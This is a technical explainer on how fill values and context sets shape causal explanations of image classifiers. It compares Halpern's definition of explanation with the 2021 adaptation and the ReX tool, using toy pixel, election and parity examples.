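# Context sets and fill values in explanations of image classifiers

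## How hiding parts of an image produces an explanation

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "ladybug", usually with a confidence score. The program receives the picture as a grid of pixels, each stored as one or a few numbers for colour and intensity. Most classifiers today are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose coefficients an algorithm has tuned on example images. Nobody can tell from those coefficients why a picture received its label. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) ask why a network classified an input the way it did. They note that an explanation can raise a user's confidence in the result, and that a nonsensical explanation may point to a fault in the system.

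An explanation of why a classifier gave an image a particular label identifies the part of the image on which that label depends. One way to find that part without examining the network's internals is to hide some of the image, run the classifier again and check whether the label changes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) brings many explanation methods into one framework and treats this removal of features as their common principle, although the methods are variously described as deleting information, ignoring features or using neutral values.

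Hiding pixels means replacing them with other content, called the fill value (also "baseline" or "masking value"). Claiming that certain pixels explain a label also requires choosing the set of images in which the claim must hold, called the context set. The explanation depends on both the fill value and the context set.

### The masking formula

A mask m is a list of ones and zeros, with 1 for a pixel that stays visible and 0 for a pixel that disappears. (Some papers reverse the code: in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), 1 stands for a masked pixel.) If x is the image and b the fill value, the masked image is

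x' = x⊙m + b⊙(1−m)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists position by position. Each position keeps its value from x where the mask has a 1 and takes its value from b where the mask has a 0. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, give the formula in this form and add that b is often zero or the mean of a dataset. Other papers, *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) among them, write only x⊙m and describe the fill in words. Read literally, the short version puts a zero in every hidden position, so the longer one has the merit of keeping the fill in view. It also makes clear that b is a whole image and need not be one flat colour. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, use this freedom: they replace the single fill value with a masking function, which allows a second picture to serve as the background.

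A four-pixel image can show what the fill does. Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 10 (white), and the pixels, in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, are x = (9, 2, 8, 2). A toy classifier adds up each column and returns "left" if the left sum exceeds the right sum by at least 7, and "other" otherwise. The sums are 17 and 4, a difference of 13, so the classifier returns "left".

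Keeping only the top-left pixel means m = (1, 0, 0, 0). A black fill then gives x' = (9, 0, 0, 0), where the difference is 9 and the label stays the same. A white fill gives x' = (9, 10, 10, 10), whose columns sum to 19 and 20, so the label changes. Keeping only the top-right pixel reverses the results. The black fill gives (0, 2, 0, 0), which changes the label, and the white fill gives (10, 2, 10, 10), whose columns sum to 20 and 12, so the label stays the same. For the same image and classifier, the bright top-left pixel therefore accounts for the label under a black fill, while the dark top-right pixel accounts for it under a white fill.

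People tend to see a flat black or grey patch as blank, but *Back to the Baseline* (2025) points out that it carries information relative to the expectations a network forms from its training images. A heavily masked photograph may also be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. ReX, a tool that searches for small sets of decisive pixels, uses a fill value of 0 by default. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) notes that this 0 is not necessarily black, because ReX inserts it after processing the image for the network.

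### A set of pixels, or a score for every pixel

Some methods return a set of pixels. A set is sufficient if keeping its pixels at their original values preserves the label in every context under consideration. It is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. When all other pixels are black, the toy picture has two minimal sufficient sets, the top-left pixel alone and the bottom-left pixel alone. Photographs often have several too. In Chockler and Halpern's example, a cat's ears and nose may suffice for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws, or its front paws and fur.

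Other methods return a heat map (or saliency map), which gives every pixel a score and shows high scores in hot colours. Many score whole regions, meaning groups of pixels that the method treats as a unit; some papers call these superpixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, two widely used tools, obtain the scores from many masked copies of the picture. They draw masks at random, record the classifier's output for each, and fit a linear formula

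g(m) = Φ₀ + Φ₁m₁ + … + Φ_d m_d

whose coefficients Φ₁ to Φ_d are the scores. According to Karakaya and Ercetin, the tools differ in how they sample the masks and in how they fit the formula: LIME uses a sparse regression, KernelSHAP a weighted least-squares fit. For the toy classifier, if the recorded output is the difference between the columns, a linear formula fits exactly. The black fill yields the scores (9, −2, 8, −2) and the white fill yields (−1, 8, −2, 8), so the hot side of the map moves from left to right.

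A heat map doesn't show how many of its hot pixels are needed to produce the label. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025) start with a fully masked image and uncover pixels, highest score first, until the classifier gives the original label again. The uncovered pixels are sufficient for the label, though perhaps not quite a minimal set. Kelly and Chockler applied their own extraction method to pixel rankings from three tools. Averaged over three networks, the sufficient sets covered about 4% of the image with ReX's ranking and about 14% with LIME's. With the ranking from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's hidden layers, the sets had about 2,600 pixels on one network and more than 30,000 on another.

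The two outputs therefore support different claims. Running the classifier once is enough to test whether a set of pixels restores the label on a given background, but not to test a score of 8 against a score of 9.

### Pixels as causes

"Sufficient in every context" has no definite meaning until the contexts are specified. The theory of actual causality, which concerns whether one particular event caused another, defines contexts formally. It describes a situation with variables and equations. Background variables get their values from outside the model, and the equations determine the rest. A context u is one complete setting of the background variables. An intervention, written X ← x, sets the variables X to the values x and overrides their equations.

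In the causal model M of a classifier, the pixels are the inputs, the label is the output, and the whole network is a single equation that computes the label from the pixels. The background variables only determine the pixel values, so a context amounts to one possible input image, and an intervention sets chosen pixels in that image to specified values.

The model assumes that painting over one pixel leaves the others unchanged. Chockler and Halpern call this a non-trivial assumption that generally fails in practice, since pixels that show a cat's ear make it likely that an eye appears below. Chockler and colleagues defend it for images because an object in front of the ear does not alter the pixels that show the eye. This defence seems right for masking, because the masking formula copies every visible pixel unchanged. A separate concern is that the classifier may not have been trained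 on masked images.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revised an older definition of cause into the one that these papers use. The values X = x are an actual cause of an outcome φ in context u if three conditions hold. First, both X = x and φ hold in u. Second, some change to X makes φ false while a (possibly empty) group of other variables is held at the values it has in u. Third, no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. If the group of held variables is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, which asks whether φ would fail to hold without X = x.

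With its right column blacked out, the toy picture has pixel values (9, 0, 8, 0). Turning the top-left pixel black leaves a difference of 8, and turning only the bottom-left pixel black leaves a difference of 9, so the picture keeps its label either way. Turning both black removes the label. Neither pixel is a cause alone, but the pair is a cause and each pixel is part of it.

Explanation brings in more than one context because the person who wants it may not know everything about the situation. Halpern, in *Causes and Explanations*, a paper with Judea Pearl, describes an explanation very roughly as a minimal set of events that suffices for the outcome even under uncertainty about the actual situation. The context set K contains the situations that remain open. In the version that Chockler and Halpern apply to images, X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if it meets four conditions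 (the sign ⊨ means that the statement on its right holds in the model and context on its left):

- In every u in K where (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ, at least one of the pixel values in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ. The rest of that cause may lie outside X.
- (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x]φ for every u in K. This is sufficiency: paint the pixels into any image in K, and the label is φ.
- X is minimal, so no strict subset of X satisfies both conditions above.
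- (M, u) ⊨ X = x ∧ φ for at least one u in K, so the explanation and the label are both true somewhere.

The causal condition applies only to images that already contain the explanation and have the label. Sufficiency must hold for every image in K, including those where the explanation's pixels originally had other values. This requirement is strict, and Chockler and Halpern also define partial explanations, with two probabilities (α, β) that measure how good each one is.

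### Three nested context sets

Halpern's definition leaves K open. The largest choice is the full context set, which contains every possible image. Any smaller set is a restricted context set. One natural restriction is the all-maskings set, which contains every picture made by hiding some part of the given image with a fixed fill value. The smallest choice is a subset of this, containing only the fully masked image. If brightness takes whole numbers from 0 to 10, the toy picture has 14,641 contexts in the full set, 16 in the all-maskings set and one in the smallest set.

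If the fully masked image is the only context in K, no context makes a proposed explanation true, because the explanation's pixels no longer have their original values. The causal condition then cannot be applied, so Chockler and colleagues define a single-context explanation by sufficiency and minimality alone. It is a minimal set of pixels that restores the original label when all other pixels are hidden. If the fully masked image already has that label, the explanation is the empty set.

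Applying sufficiency and minimality to the toy picture gives these results:

| Context set K | Black fill | White fill |
|---|---|---|
| Fully masked image alone | top left, or bottom left | top right, or bottom right |
| All maskings of the image | both left pixels | both right pixels |
| Every possible image | all four pixels | all four pixels |

Under the black fill, a single left pixel is no longer sufficient once K includes all maskings. One of those maskings hides the other left pixel and leaves the right column visible, which lowers the difference to 5 or 4. Both left pixels together are no longer sufficient once K includes every image, because the right column can then be white.

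Explanations grow down the table because a set of pixels that is sufficient throughout a large K is also sufficient throughout any smaller K inside it, and so must contain a minimal sufficient set for the smaller K. The two sets may be the same, but a sufficient set for the larger K can never be only part of a minimal sufficient set for the smaller one.

Image classifiers are not monotonic, meaning that uncovering more of an object can make the classifier stop giving it the right label. A set of pixels that produces a label when the rest of the image is fully masked therefore may not produce it under all maskings. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that the network ResNet50 labels "ladybug" with confidence 0.46. A small set of its pixels on a masked background also gets "ladybug". Uncovering a few more pixels (ten according to the caption, twenty according to the text) changes the label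 to "eft", a young newt. The toy classifier behaves the same way: (9, 0, 0, 0) has the label "left", (9, 2, 0, 2) does not, and the complete picture has it again.

The bottom row of the table does not depend on the fill, because b appears nowhere in Halpern's definition and the set of all possible images already includes every possible content for the remaining pixels. The fill value b and the context set K are separate choices, but b affects K when the contexts are themselves masked images, because each context then contains b. Changing the fill in that case replaces the masked images with others without changing the size of K, and the definition does not determine which way the explanation will change. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) similarly cautions that the effectiveness of sets that are sufficient relative to a single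 baseline depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

Differences in notation can obscure the link between fill values and the context set K. Chockler and Halpern let each pixel variable range over colours, so a fill value enters only through the choice of K. Chockler and colleagues use variables that are 1 for visible and 0 for hidden. This puts the fill value in the equation for the output and limits the contexts to maskings of one image from the start.

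A context set can also hold several fills. Kelly and Chockler define explanations over contexts that come from different masking functions, and such an explanation must hold for all of them. If K consists of the all-black and the all-white picture, no single pixel of the toy image is sufficient any more. The top-left pixel together with either right-hand pixel is sufficient, because (9, 2, 0, 0) and (9, 2, 10, 10) both have a difference of exactly 7.

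## Every image or a chosen set: two versions of one definition

Halpern's definition of explanation works with any context set K. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) adapted the definition to machine learning to compare two families of tools. Feature attribution tools, such as LIME and SHAP (including KernelSHAP), score each input feature. Counterfactual tools search for a slightly altered input that gets a different output. The 2021 paper used tables of income and credit data, but Chockler and Halpern extend the analysis to image classifiers, where the features are pixels. They observe that Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues claimed to use Halpern's definition but did not quite do so. The 2021 version differs from the original in three places, only one of which concerns the context set.

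### Where the 2021 version departs from Halpern's

Both versions contain a causal condition, which Chockler and Halpern call the necessity clause. Halpern's clause requires only that some pixel value from the explanation be part of an actual cause. The 2021 clause is stricter. It requires the explanation to contain a complete actual cause, so any explanation that meets it also meets Halpern's clause.

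The versions also differ on what a test for causes may hold fixed. Halpern's test changes the suspected cause and may hold other variables fixed, but only at their values in the context. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, motivate this with a well-known story. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Without Suzy's throw the bottle would still have broken, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If the test holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. The same argument can't make Billy's throw a cause, because it would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, which is false.

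The 2021 version lets the held variables take any values, so on a literal reading Billy's throw would count too. In an example from the 2021 paper, a classifier has three features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. With all three features at 1, the sum is 0.6. Changing x₂ to 0 lowers it to 0.5, so the output stays at 1. Mothilal and colleagues still count x₂ = 1 as an actual cause, because if x₃ is first set to 0, changing x₂ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.4 and the output becomes 0. Under Halpern's definition, x₃ has to stay at 1, and x₂ = 1 is only part of a cause, together with x₃ = 1.

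Chockler and Halpern consider this difference a minor oversight, since the 2021 paper concentrates on but-for causes, where the test holds nothing fixed. If pixels don't influence one another, holding some of them fixed has no effect anyway, because repainting one pixel leaves the others at their actual values.

Finally, Chockler and Halpern read the 2021 version as fixing K at the full context set, though the 2021 paper does not do this throughout. It defines an ideal explanation relative to "a set of contexts U", and a later passage distinguishes attribution tools by the contexts they use. On this account, LIME estimates sufficiency over random samples near the input. Shapley values, the averages that SHAP estimates, use every configuration of the other features, of which there are 2^(m−1) for m binary features. But the paper introduces sufficiency as a condition on all possible contexts,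 and it never uses a smaller K to represent what somebody already knows, which was the original purpose of K.

### An election that one vote decides

Chockler and Halpern test the two versions on an election with one candidate. Three voters, A, B and C, each vote for the candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. A = 1 means that A voted. K contains all eight contexts, one for each combination of votes and abstentions.

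By Halpern's definition, A = 1 explains the win. It is sufficient, because adding A's vote to any of the eight contexts produces a win. It is minimal, because an empty explanation fails in the context where nobody votes. It also meets the causal condition, which concerns the four contexts in which A voted, because in each of them the cause consists of all the votes cast, including A's. If A alone voted, A = 1 is the cause. If A and C voted, neither vote alone is a cause, because the other would still have won the election, but the two votes together are. By the same reasoning, B = 1 and C = 1 are each explanations too.

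A = 1 fails the 2021 clause. In the context where A and C voted, the only cause is the pair of votes, and an explanation that contains only A's vote does not include that pair. Adding B's vote doesn't help, because in the context where all three voted, the only cause is all three votes. The only explanation made up of votes that passes is A = 1, B = 1 and C = 1 together. Chockler and Halpern call it the only explanation under the 2021 version, but complete lists that include abstentions, such as A = 1, B = 0, C = 0, also pass, although they are false of an election in which everybody voted.

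This result holds only if "actual cause" is read as but-for cause or as Halpern defines it. Under the literal 2021 wording, A = 1 would be a cause on its own, because one could set B and C to abstain whatever they really did.

The two versions disagreed only because of the necessity clause, since both used the same eight contexts as K. A further calculation, which is not in Chockler and Halpern's paper, changes only K, restricting it to the four contexts in which C abstains. The 2021 clause still rejects A = 1, because A and B may both have voted, but it now accepts A = 1 and B = 1 together. Halpern's definition still accepts A = 1 alone.

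| Context set K | Halpern's clause | 2021 clause |
|---|---|---|
| All eight contexts | A = 1, or B = 1, or C = 1 | A = 1, B = 1 and C = 1 together |
| C abstains | A = 1, or B = 1 | A = 1 and B = 1 together |
| B and C abstain | A = 1 | A = 1 |

Under the 2021 clause, the explanation lists every vote that might have been cast, so its size depends closely on K. Under Halpern's clause, each explanation always has one vote, and a smaller K only reduces the number of alternative explanations. The two clauses give the same explanation once K rules out a second vote.

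The cat photograph in Chockler and Halpern's paper has the same structure, since three separate groups of pixels are each enough for the label "cat". If each group counts as one region, the regions correspond to the three voters. Each region is an explanation under Halpern's definition, but under the 2021 version the only explanation is all three together, which is most of the cat. Chockler and Halpern find the larger explanation unreasonable and note that most existing tools isolate one sufficient part of the picture, as Halpern's definition would.

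The larger answer is useful to someone who wants to know what would have to disappear before the label changed, since that requires all three regions. This is a question about causes, which Halpern's framework already answers separately. *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) shows how causes and explanations differ. If either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, and both occur, the cause is the pair and either one is an explanation. If the fire needs both, each one alone is a cause and the explanation is the pair. Requiring every explanation to contain a complete cause merges two notions that the framework was designed to distinguish.

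### Goodness (α, β)

Few sets of pixels satisfy the definition in every context, so both papers also grade partial explanations. The grades need a probability for each context, which for a classifier is the probability of encountering each image. In Chockler and Halpern's version, X = x is a partial explanation of φ with goodness (α, β) relative to K if it meets four conditions:

- Among the contexts in K where X = x and φ both hold, the probability that some value in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ is at least α.
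- The probability of a context in K where painting in X = x produces φ is at least β.
- No strict subset of X reaches both bounds.
- X = x and φ hold together in at least one context in K.

If every context has positive probability and the probabilities over K add up to 1, goodness (1, 1) is equivalent to the full definition. Lowering the bounds can let a smaller set of pixels qualify.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the grades with the head of a cat in a photograph, assuming that all images are equally likely. The highest possible β is the share of images that would get the label "cat" with the head pasted onto them. A tiny head might produce that label only in the original photograph, while a head that fills most of the frame would produce it far more often. The α grade measures how often the head contributes to the label "cat" among images that already contain the head and have that label.

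Mothilal and colleagues used the two grades to sort existing tools, with counterfactual methods looking for features with a high α, and LIME and SHAP for features with a high β. They then estimated both grades for the top features from LIME and SHAP, using 200 test cases from each of three datasets. For necessity, they let a counterfactual tool change only the feature in question and counted how often it could alter the output. For sufficiency, they froze that feature and let the tool change everything else. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features reached 50% on necessity. On that dataset and an income dataset, sufficiency was close to zero, because the tool nearly always found a way to change the output with the top feature frozen. A high attribution score therefore doesn't imply a high α or a high β. These estimates depend on the tool that generated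 the altered inputs, and the 2021 paper acknowledges that different search methods correspond to different sets of contexts.

### Theorem 1: when no search for causes is necessary

Checking the causal condition directly is laborious because the pixel under test may belong to a cause whose other members lie anywhere in the image. Chockler and Halpern's Theorem 1 gives five conditions under which there is no need to search for those members.

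The theorem concerns sufficient causes. X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in context u if X = x and φ hold in u, some value in X = x is part of an actual cause of φ there, painting in X = x produces φ in every context of the model, and X is minimal. Now let X′ be a set of variables such that:

- (a) the variables in X′ are causally independent, so that setting some of them does not alter the others;
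- (b) the context determines X′, meaning that for every combination of values there is a context that produces it;
- (c) X′ includes every variable that feeds directly into φ;
- (d) some setting of X′ makes φ false in u;
- (e) X is a subset of X′.

Then X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in u exactly when it meets the other three requirements. The causal one follows.

For an image classifier, X′ is the set of all pixels. Conditions (a) and (b) are assumptions of the model, (c) holds because the label depends only on pixels, and (e) holds for any explanation made of pixels. The remaining condition, (d), requires only that some image get a different label.

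To prove this, let Y be a smallest set of pixels in the image u that can be changed to remove the label. If Y contained no pixel from X, the altered image would still contain X = x, and by sufficiency it would still have the label, contradicting the choice of Y. So Y contains a pixel from X. Y is also an actual cause, because changing it removes the label and changing only some of its pixels does not.

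This requires condition (a). Chockler and Halpern describe a model in which A copies B, and the outcome is 1 if either is 1. When both are 1, setting A to 1 always produces the outcome, so A = 1 is sufficient and minimal. But B = 1 is a cause by itself, since changing B also changes A, and A = 1 is not part of any cause.

Chockler and Halpern add that under these conditions one can drop the causal condition from the definition of explanation too. This works for the full context set but can fail for a smaller K, because the proof applies sufficiency to the altered image, which K may not contain. Suppose, in another example that is not from their paper, that the election rule changes so that B's vote alone elects the candidate, while A and C can do so without B only by voting together. K contains two contexts: in the first, A and B voted and C abstained, and in the second, only C voted. A =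 1 is sufficient throughout K because B's vote already wins in the first context and A's vote joins C's in the second. It is also minimal, since without it the candidate loses in the second context. But in the first context B's vote is the whole cause and A's vote contributed nothing, so Halpern's definition rejects A = 1, even though it passes a check of sufficiency and minimality alone.

There is no such gap in the model that Kelly and Chockler use, which has variables for visible and hidden pixels. Its only contexts are the maskings of one image, so the set of all maskings is its full context set. Theorem 1 therefore applies, provided that some masking removes the label.

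### Theorem 2: repainting only the explanation

Theorem 1 has no obvious counterpart for partial explanations. With probabilities, X = x may be sufficient in one group of contexts and part of a cause in another, and the proof needs both in the same place. Theorem 2 offers a different shortcut. For the causal model of an image classifier with output O, X = x is a partial explanation of O = o with goodness (α, β), both above zero, if:

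- the probability of a context in K where painting in X = x produces the label o is at least β;
- no strict subset of X reaches β;
- among the contexts in K where X = x and O = o hold, the probability that some repainting of X alone changes the label is at least α.

The last condition saves work because it can be checked by repainting the pixels of the explanation and running the classifier, without searching the rest of the image for the missing members of a cause. If some repainting of X changes the label, a minimal part of X that does so is a but-for cause. The condition is therefore the 2021 necessity clause in probabilistic form, and by Theorem 2, satisfying that clause is enough to satisfy Halpern's.

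It is enough, but often much more than necessary. In the original election, with all eight contexts equally likely, A voted in four winning contexts, and withdrawing A's vote changes the result in only one of them. Theorem 2 therefore guarantees only α = 1/4 for the explanation A = 1, although the definition gives α = 1. The three votes together pass the condition on α with probability 1 but fail the condition on subsets, because A = 1 alone already reaches β = 1. The three votes, which the 2021 version returns, therefore satisfy the stricter necessity clause but are not an explanation by Halpern's definition.

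Dependence between variables creates a similar gap. Chockler and Halpern turn the story of Suzy and Billy into two coupled pixels, where switching on the first turns the second off, and the label is "active" if either is lit. Power to the first pixel explains the label with goodness (1, 1). But if both pixels have power, cutting power to the first lets the second light up, so the label stays "active".

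Their parity example shows that the condition on α can also fail for a good reason, even when the pixels are independent. An image has 2n + 1 pixels, each 0 or 1. If the first pixel is 0, the image gets the label 0 when the other 2n pixels contain an even number of zeros, possibly none. If the first pixel is 1, the image gets the label 0 when that number is even and at least two. The number is even with probability 0.9, and the first pixel is 0 with probability 1/2.

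One candidate explanation of the label 0 is "the first pixel is 0". Setting the first pixel to 0 produces the label whenever the number of zeros is even, so β = 0.9. The empty set falls just short of 0.9 because it loses the images where the first pixel is 1 and the others contain no zeros. The explanation is therefore sufficient and minimal. But if the other pixels contain two zeros, changing the first pixel has no effect, while changing any one of the others makes the number odd and removes the label. Each of the others is then a cause by itself, so no minimal cause includes the first pixel. The first pixel matters only when all the other pixels are 1. If the 2^(2n−1) ways to have an even number of zeros are equally likely, α is 1/2^(2n−1), which is 1/512 with eleven pixels.

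In the election, the condition on α failed because it did not count a cause that lay partly outside the explanation. In the parity example no cause goes uncounted, and the first pixel really is irrelevant to almost every image with the label. Chockler and Halpern call the example somewhat contrived and doubt that independent pixels produce many interesting cases like it. It still shows that we can infer nothing about α from a high β.

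The condition on α also depends on which images K contains. Chockler and Halpern imagine a K containing only photographs that show the whole cat in plain view. If the head is small, repainting it may never remove the label, because the body is enough to keep it, so they conclude that α = 0. That value comes from the shortcut in Theorem 2, but under the definition the head could still be part of a cause together with the body, just as A's vote was part of a cause with C's.

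### Nested context sets

When one context set K contains another, every minimal sufficient set for the larger K contains a minimal sufficient set for the smaller one, as the four-pixel picture showed. This nesting rule is the one predictable effect of changing K, and it covers sufficiency and minimality.

The causal condition also carries over to the smaller K, in both Halpern's version and the 2021 version, because each imposes it on every context separately, so removing contexts can't create a violation. The requirement that the explanation be true somewhere in K may not carry over. When K shrank to the contexts in which C abstains, C = 1 stopped being an explanation, and no part of it became one, because C = 1 is false in all of those contexts. If the smaller K includes the original image, any explanation made of that image's pixel values is true in at least that context, so the nesting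 rule holds for the whole definition.

In Halpern's forest example, a fire needs both lightning and a match. When K contains all four combinations of the two, the only explanation of the fire is lightning and match together. If the person asking already knows that lightning struck, only two contexts remain, and the match alone is the explanation. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) similarly shows, using logic without causal models, that when background knowledge rules out some inputs, the reasons for a decision stay the same length or get shorter.

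Kelly and Chockler state the inclusion in reverse. In their lemma, every explanation for a K that includes the fully masked image lies inside some single-context explanation. The four-pixel picture with a black fill is a counterexample, because both left pixels are needed across all maskings but either one is enough on the fully masked image. Their proof correctly begins by observing that sufficiency throughout K implies sufficiency on the fully masked image, but this gives the opposite of the lemma's inclusion.

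A smaller K reduces the contexts in which an explanation has to be sufficient and the contexts from which a test for causes starts, but it does not restrict the values that the test may use. In the forest where lightning is certain, every context in K includes lightning. Lightning is still a cause of the fire when lightning and the match both occur, because the test may set lightning to "absent", and then there is no fire. Lightning fails as an explanation only because it is not sufficient without the match. Likewise, if K contains only photographs with natural colours, the test may still set a pixel to purple. The permitted values come from the range of each variable, so excluding purple requires changing the model, for instance by allowing each pixel only two states, visible and hidden.

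## The ReX tool: all maskings or one fully masked image

ReX, the tool that searches for small sets of decisive pixels, gives each pixel only these two states, so every context is a masking of one image. K can then contain all the maskings or only the fully masked image. The two versions of *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, the paper that describes ReX, differ on this. In the 2025 version, Chockler and colleagues use all maskings and claim that this is equivalent to using the fully masked image alone. In the 2026 version, they define explanations directly on the fully masked image.

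### From a background colour to a context set

The definition behind ReX is older than its causal framework. *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (Sun, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) defined an explanation as a minimal subset of an image's pixels that is enough for the classifier to give the label when all other pixels have the background colour. The paper adapted the definition loosely from Halpern and Pearl, leaving out the parts about causal models and contexts.

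Their tool, DeepCover, ranks pixels using fault localization, a method from software testing that scores each statement of a program by how often it runs in failed and in successful tests. DeepCover treats each pixel as a statement and each of 2,000 randomly masked copies of the image as a test. It then uncovers pixels on the plain background, starting with the highest-ranked, until the label returns. When Sun and colleagues ran it on 1,000 images with the network VGG16, nearly 40% of the images needed no more than a tenth of their pixels to regain the label.

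In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) took K to be the all-maskings set, with every masking equally likely. They stated that Halpern's definition is then equivalent to the older one, where everything outside the explanation is hidden. The 2025 version of the ReX paper repeats this choice of K and the claim. Both papers credit the equivalence to Chockler and Halpern, but the two theorems in the previous section only shorten the search for causes. Theorem 2 still measures sufficiency across all of K, and neither theorem replaces K with a single image.

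In the revised version, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2026, Chockler and colleagues adopt the single-context explanation. They write in an appendix that explanations in Halpern's sense, which refer to a set of contexts, are "not suitable for our purposes". They add that requiring an explanation to be sufficient whatever the other pixels are, much as the tool Anchors does, gives less intuitive results for images. That objection applies to the full context set, not to the much smaller all-maskings set.

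The 2026 version keeps its link with actual causality through Halpern's definition of a cause. The fully masked image normally lacks the original label. Chockler and colleagues prove that a set of pixels is a single-context explanation exactly when hiding those pixels is an actual cause of the label's absence. Because the pixels do not influence one another, it is enough to use the but-for test, which checks whether the label would still be absent if these pixels were visible.

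### Three regions on which the definitions disagree

The following calculation, which is not in any of these papers, tests the claimed equivalence. Divide a picture into three regions and let the letters A, B and C mean that a region is visible. The classifier gives the original label according to the rule

label = A and (not B or C)

Three of the eight maskings have the label: the one that shows A alone, the one that shows A and C, and the unmasked picture.

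On the fully masked background, uncovering A restores the label, so the explanation is {A}. Across all maskings, {A} is not sufficient, because one masking shows only B, and uncovering A there leaves C masked and does not restore the label. Keeping C visible as well prevents this, so the explanation is {A, C}.

| Context set K | Contexts | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fully masked image alone | 1 | {A} |
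| Maskings that hide B | 4 | {A} |
| All maskings | 8 | {A, C} |

The explanations follow the nesting rule, but which contexts are used matters more than how many. Four contexts that all hide B give the same explanation as one. Two contexts, the fully masked image and the masking that shows only B, are enough to require {A, C}.

The two definitions differ because revealing B can undo the label that A produces. With a monotonic classifier they would be equivalent, because any set that restored the label on the masked background would keep it as more of the picture was revealed. Real classifiers do behave like the three-region example. In the ladybug photograph from Kelly and Chockler, the classifier outputs "ladybug" for a small set of pixels (region A), switches to "eft" when a few more are revealed (region B), and returns to "ladybug" when the rest of the picture is revealed (region C).

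The goodness grades measure the disagreement. If all eight maskings are equally likely, as the 2025 version assumes, uncovering A produces the label unless B is visible and C is hidden, so β is 3/4. Hiding A removes the label in each of the three maskings that have it, so α is 1. Over all maskings, {A} is therefore a partial explanation with goodness (1, 3/4), and {A, C} is a full explanation.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what the label depends on in the actual picture. Hiding only C in the unmasked image leaves A and B visible and changes the label. The single-context explanation {A} does not show this, because B is hidden on a masked background, so C has nothing to counteract.

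### When the explanation is empty

A single-context explanation contains no pixels if the fully masked image already has the label being explained. For example, the four-pixel toy classifier labels an all-black picture "other" because the column sums are equal. With a black fill, the explanation of every picture labeled "other" is therefore the empty set.

Sun and colleagues ruled this case out, arguing that too small a set of pixels would not be sufficient. This is true only if the plain background has a different label. The 2026 version allows the empty explanation but has to exclude the case from its result about causes, because nothing can cause the label's absence when the label is present. The greedy procedure in the 2025 version adds a pixel before its first test, so as written it never returns the empty set.

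### The difficulty of finding an exact explanation

Testing whether a candidate set is sufficient on the masked background takes one run of the classifier. Minimality is harder to check, because any smaller set inside the candidate might also restore the label. If the classifier were monotonic, removing each pixel in turn would be enough. Without monotonicity, a set can pass this test and still not be minimal. Suppose a label requires region A together with either both or neither of regions B and C. The set {A, B, C} loses the label if any one region is hidden, yet A alone restores it.

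Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is a single-context explanation is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every wrong candidate has a refutation that is quick to check. Here the refutation is either a run in which the candidate fails to restore the label or a smaller set inside the candidate that restores it. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, and all known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

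The proof starts from a standard problem in logic, deciding whether a formula φ is false for every assignment of true and false to its variables. Each variable stands for a pixel, true if visible and false if hidden. The proof then builds a classifier that gives the label when either φ is true or every pixel is visible, but not both. If φ is never true, only the whole picture has the label, so the explanation is the whole picture. If φ is true for some partial masking, that masking has the label, so the whole picture is not minimal. If φ is true for the whole picture, the whole picture does not have the label. A quick way to confirm that the whole picture is the explanation would therefore also quickly confirm that φ is never true.

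The 2025 version had placed the problem in DP, a class whose problems combine a question in NP with one in co-NP and which computer scientists believe to be harder. When the contexts are all maskings, the difficulty is in testing sufficiency, because each test may involve exponentially many maskings. Removing pixels one at a time is enough to test minimality, since a set that is sufficient in every masking stays sufficient when pixels are added. Kelly and Chockler state that deciding explanations for a set of contexts K is also co-NP-complete. Their proof assumes that one can quickly check whether a smaller set is sufficient in every context in K. This holds for a short list of contexts, but an image with n pixels has 2ⁿ maskings.

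### How ReX searches

ReX avoids the exact problem by ranking the pixels and then building a set from the top of the ranking. The ranking rests on a measure called responsibility. In the 2025 version, a region's responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other regions that must already be hidden, without loss of the label, before hiding this region removes it. A region whose removal changes the label by itself scores 1. One that matters only after another region has disappeared scores 1/2, and one that never matters scores 0. The algorithm in the 2025 version then works as follows:

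1. ReX divides the image at random into four regions. These can be visible in 15 different combinations, not counting the fully masked image. One combination is the original picture, so the classifier has to label 14 masked copies.
2. From the labels, ReX calculates a responsibility score for each region.
3. It divides the important regions into four again and repeats the test inside them. If two regions are needed together, ReX leaves one fully visible while it refines the other, then swaps them. By default it pursues only the smallest combination that kept the label.
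4. A branch of the search ends when a region has fewer than 10 pixels, when all four regions have the same score, or when no combination keeps the label.
5. ReX shares each region's score equally among its pixels. It then starts again with another random division, 20 times by default, and averages the scores.
6. Starting from a fully masked image, ReX uncovers pixels in order of their average score and stops as soon as the original label returns.

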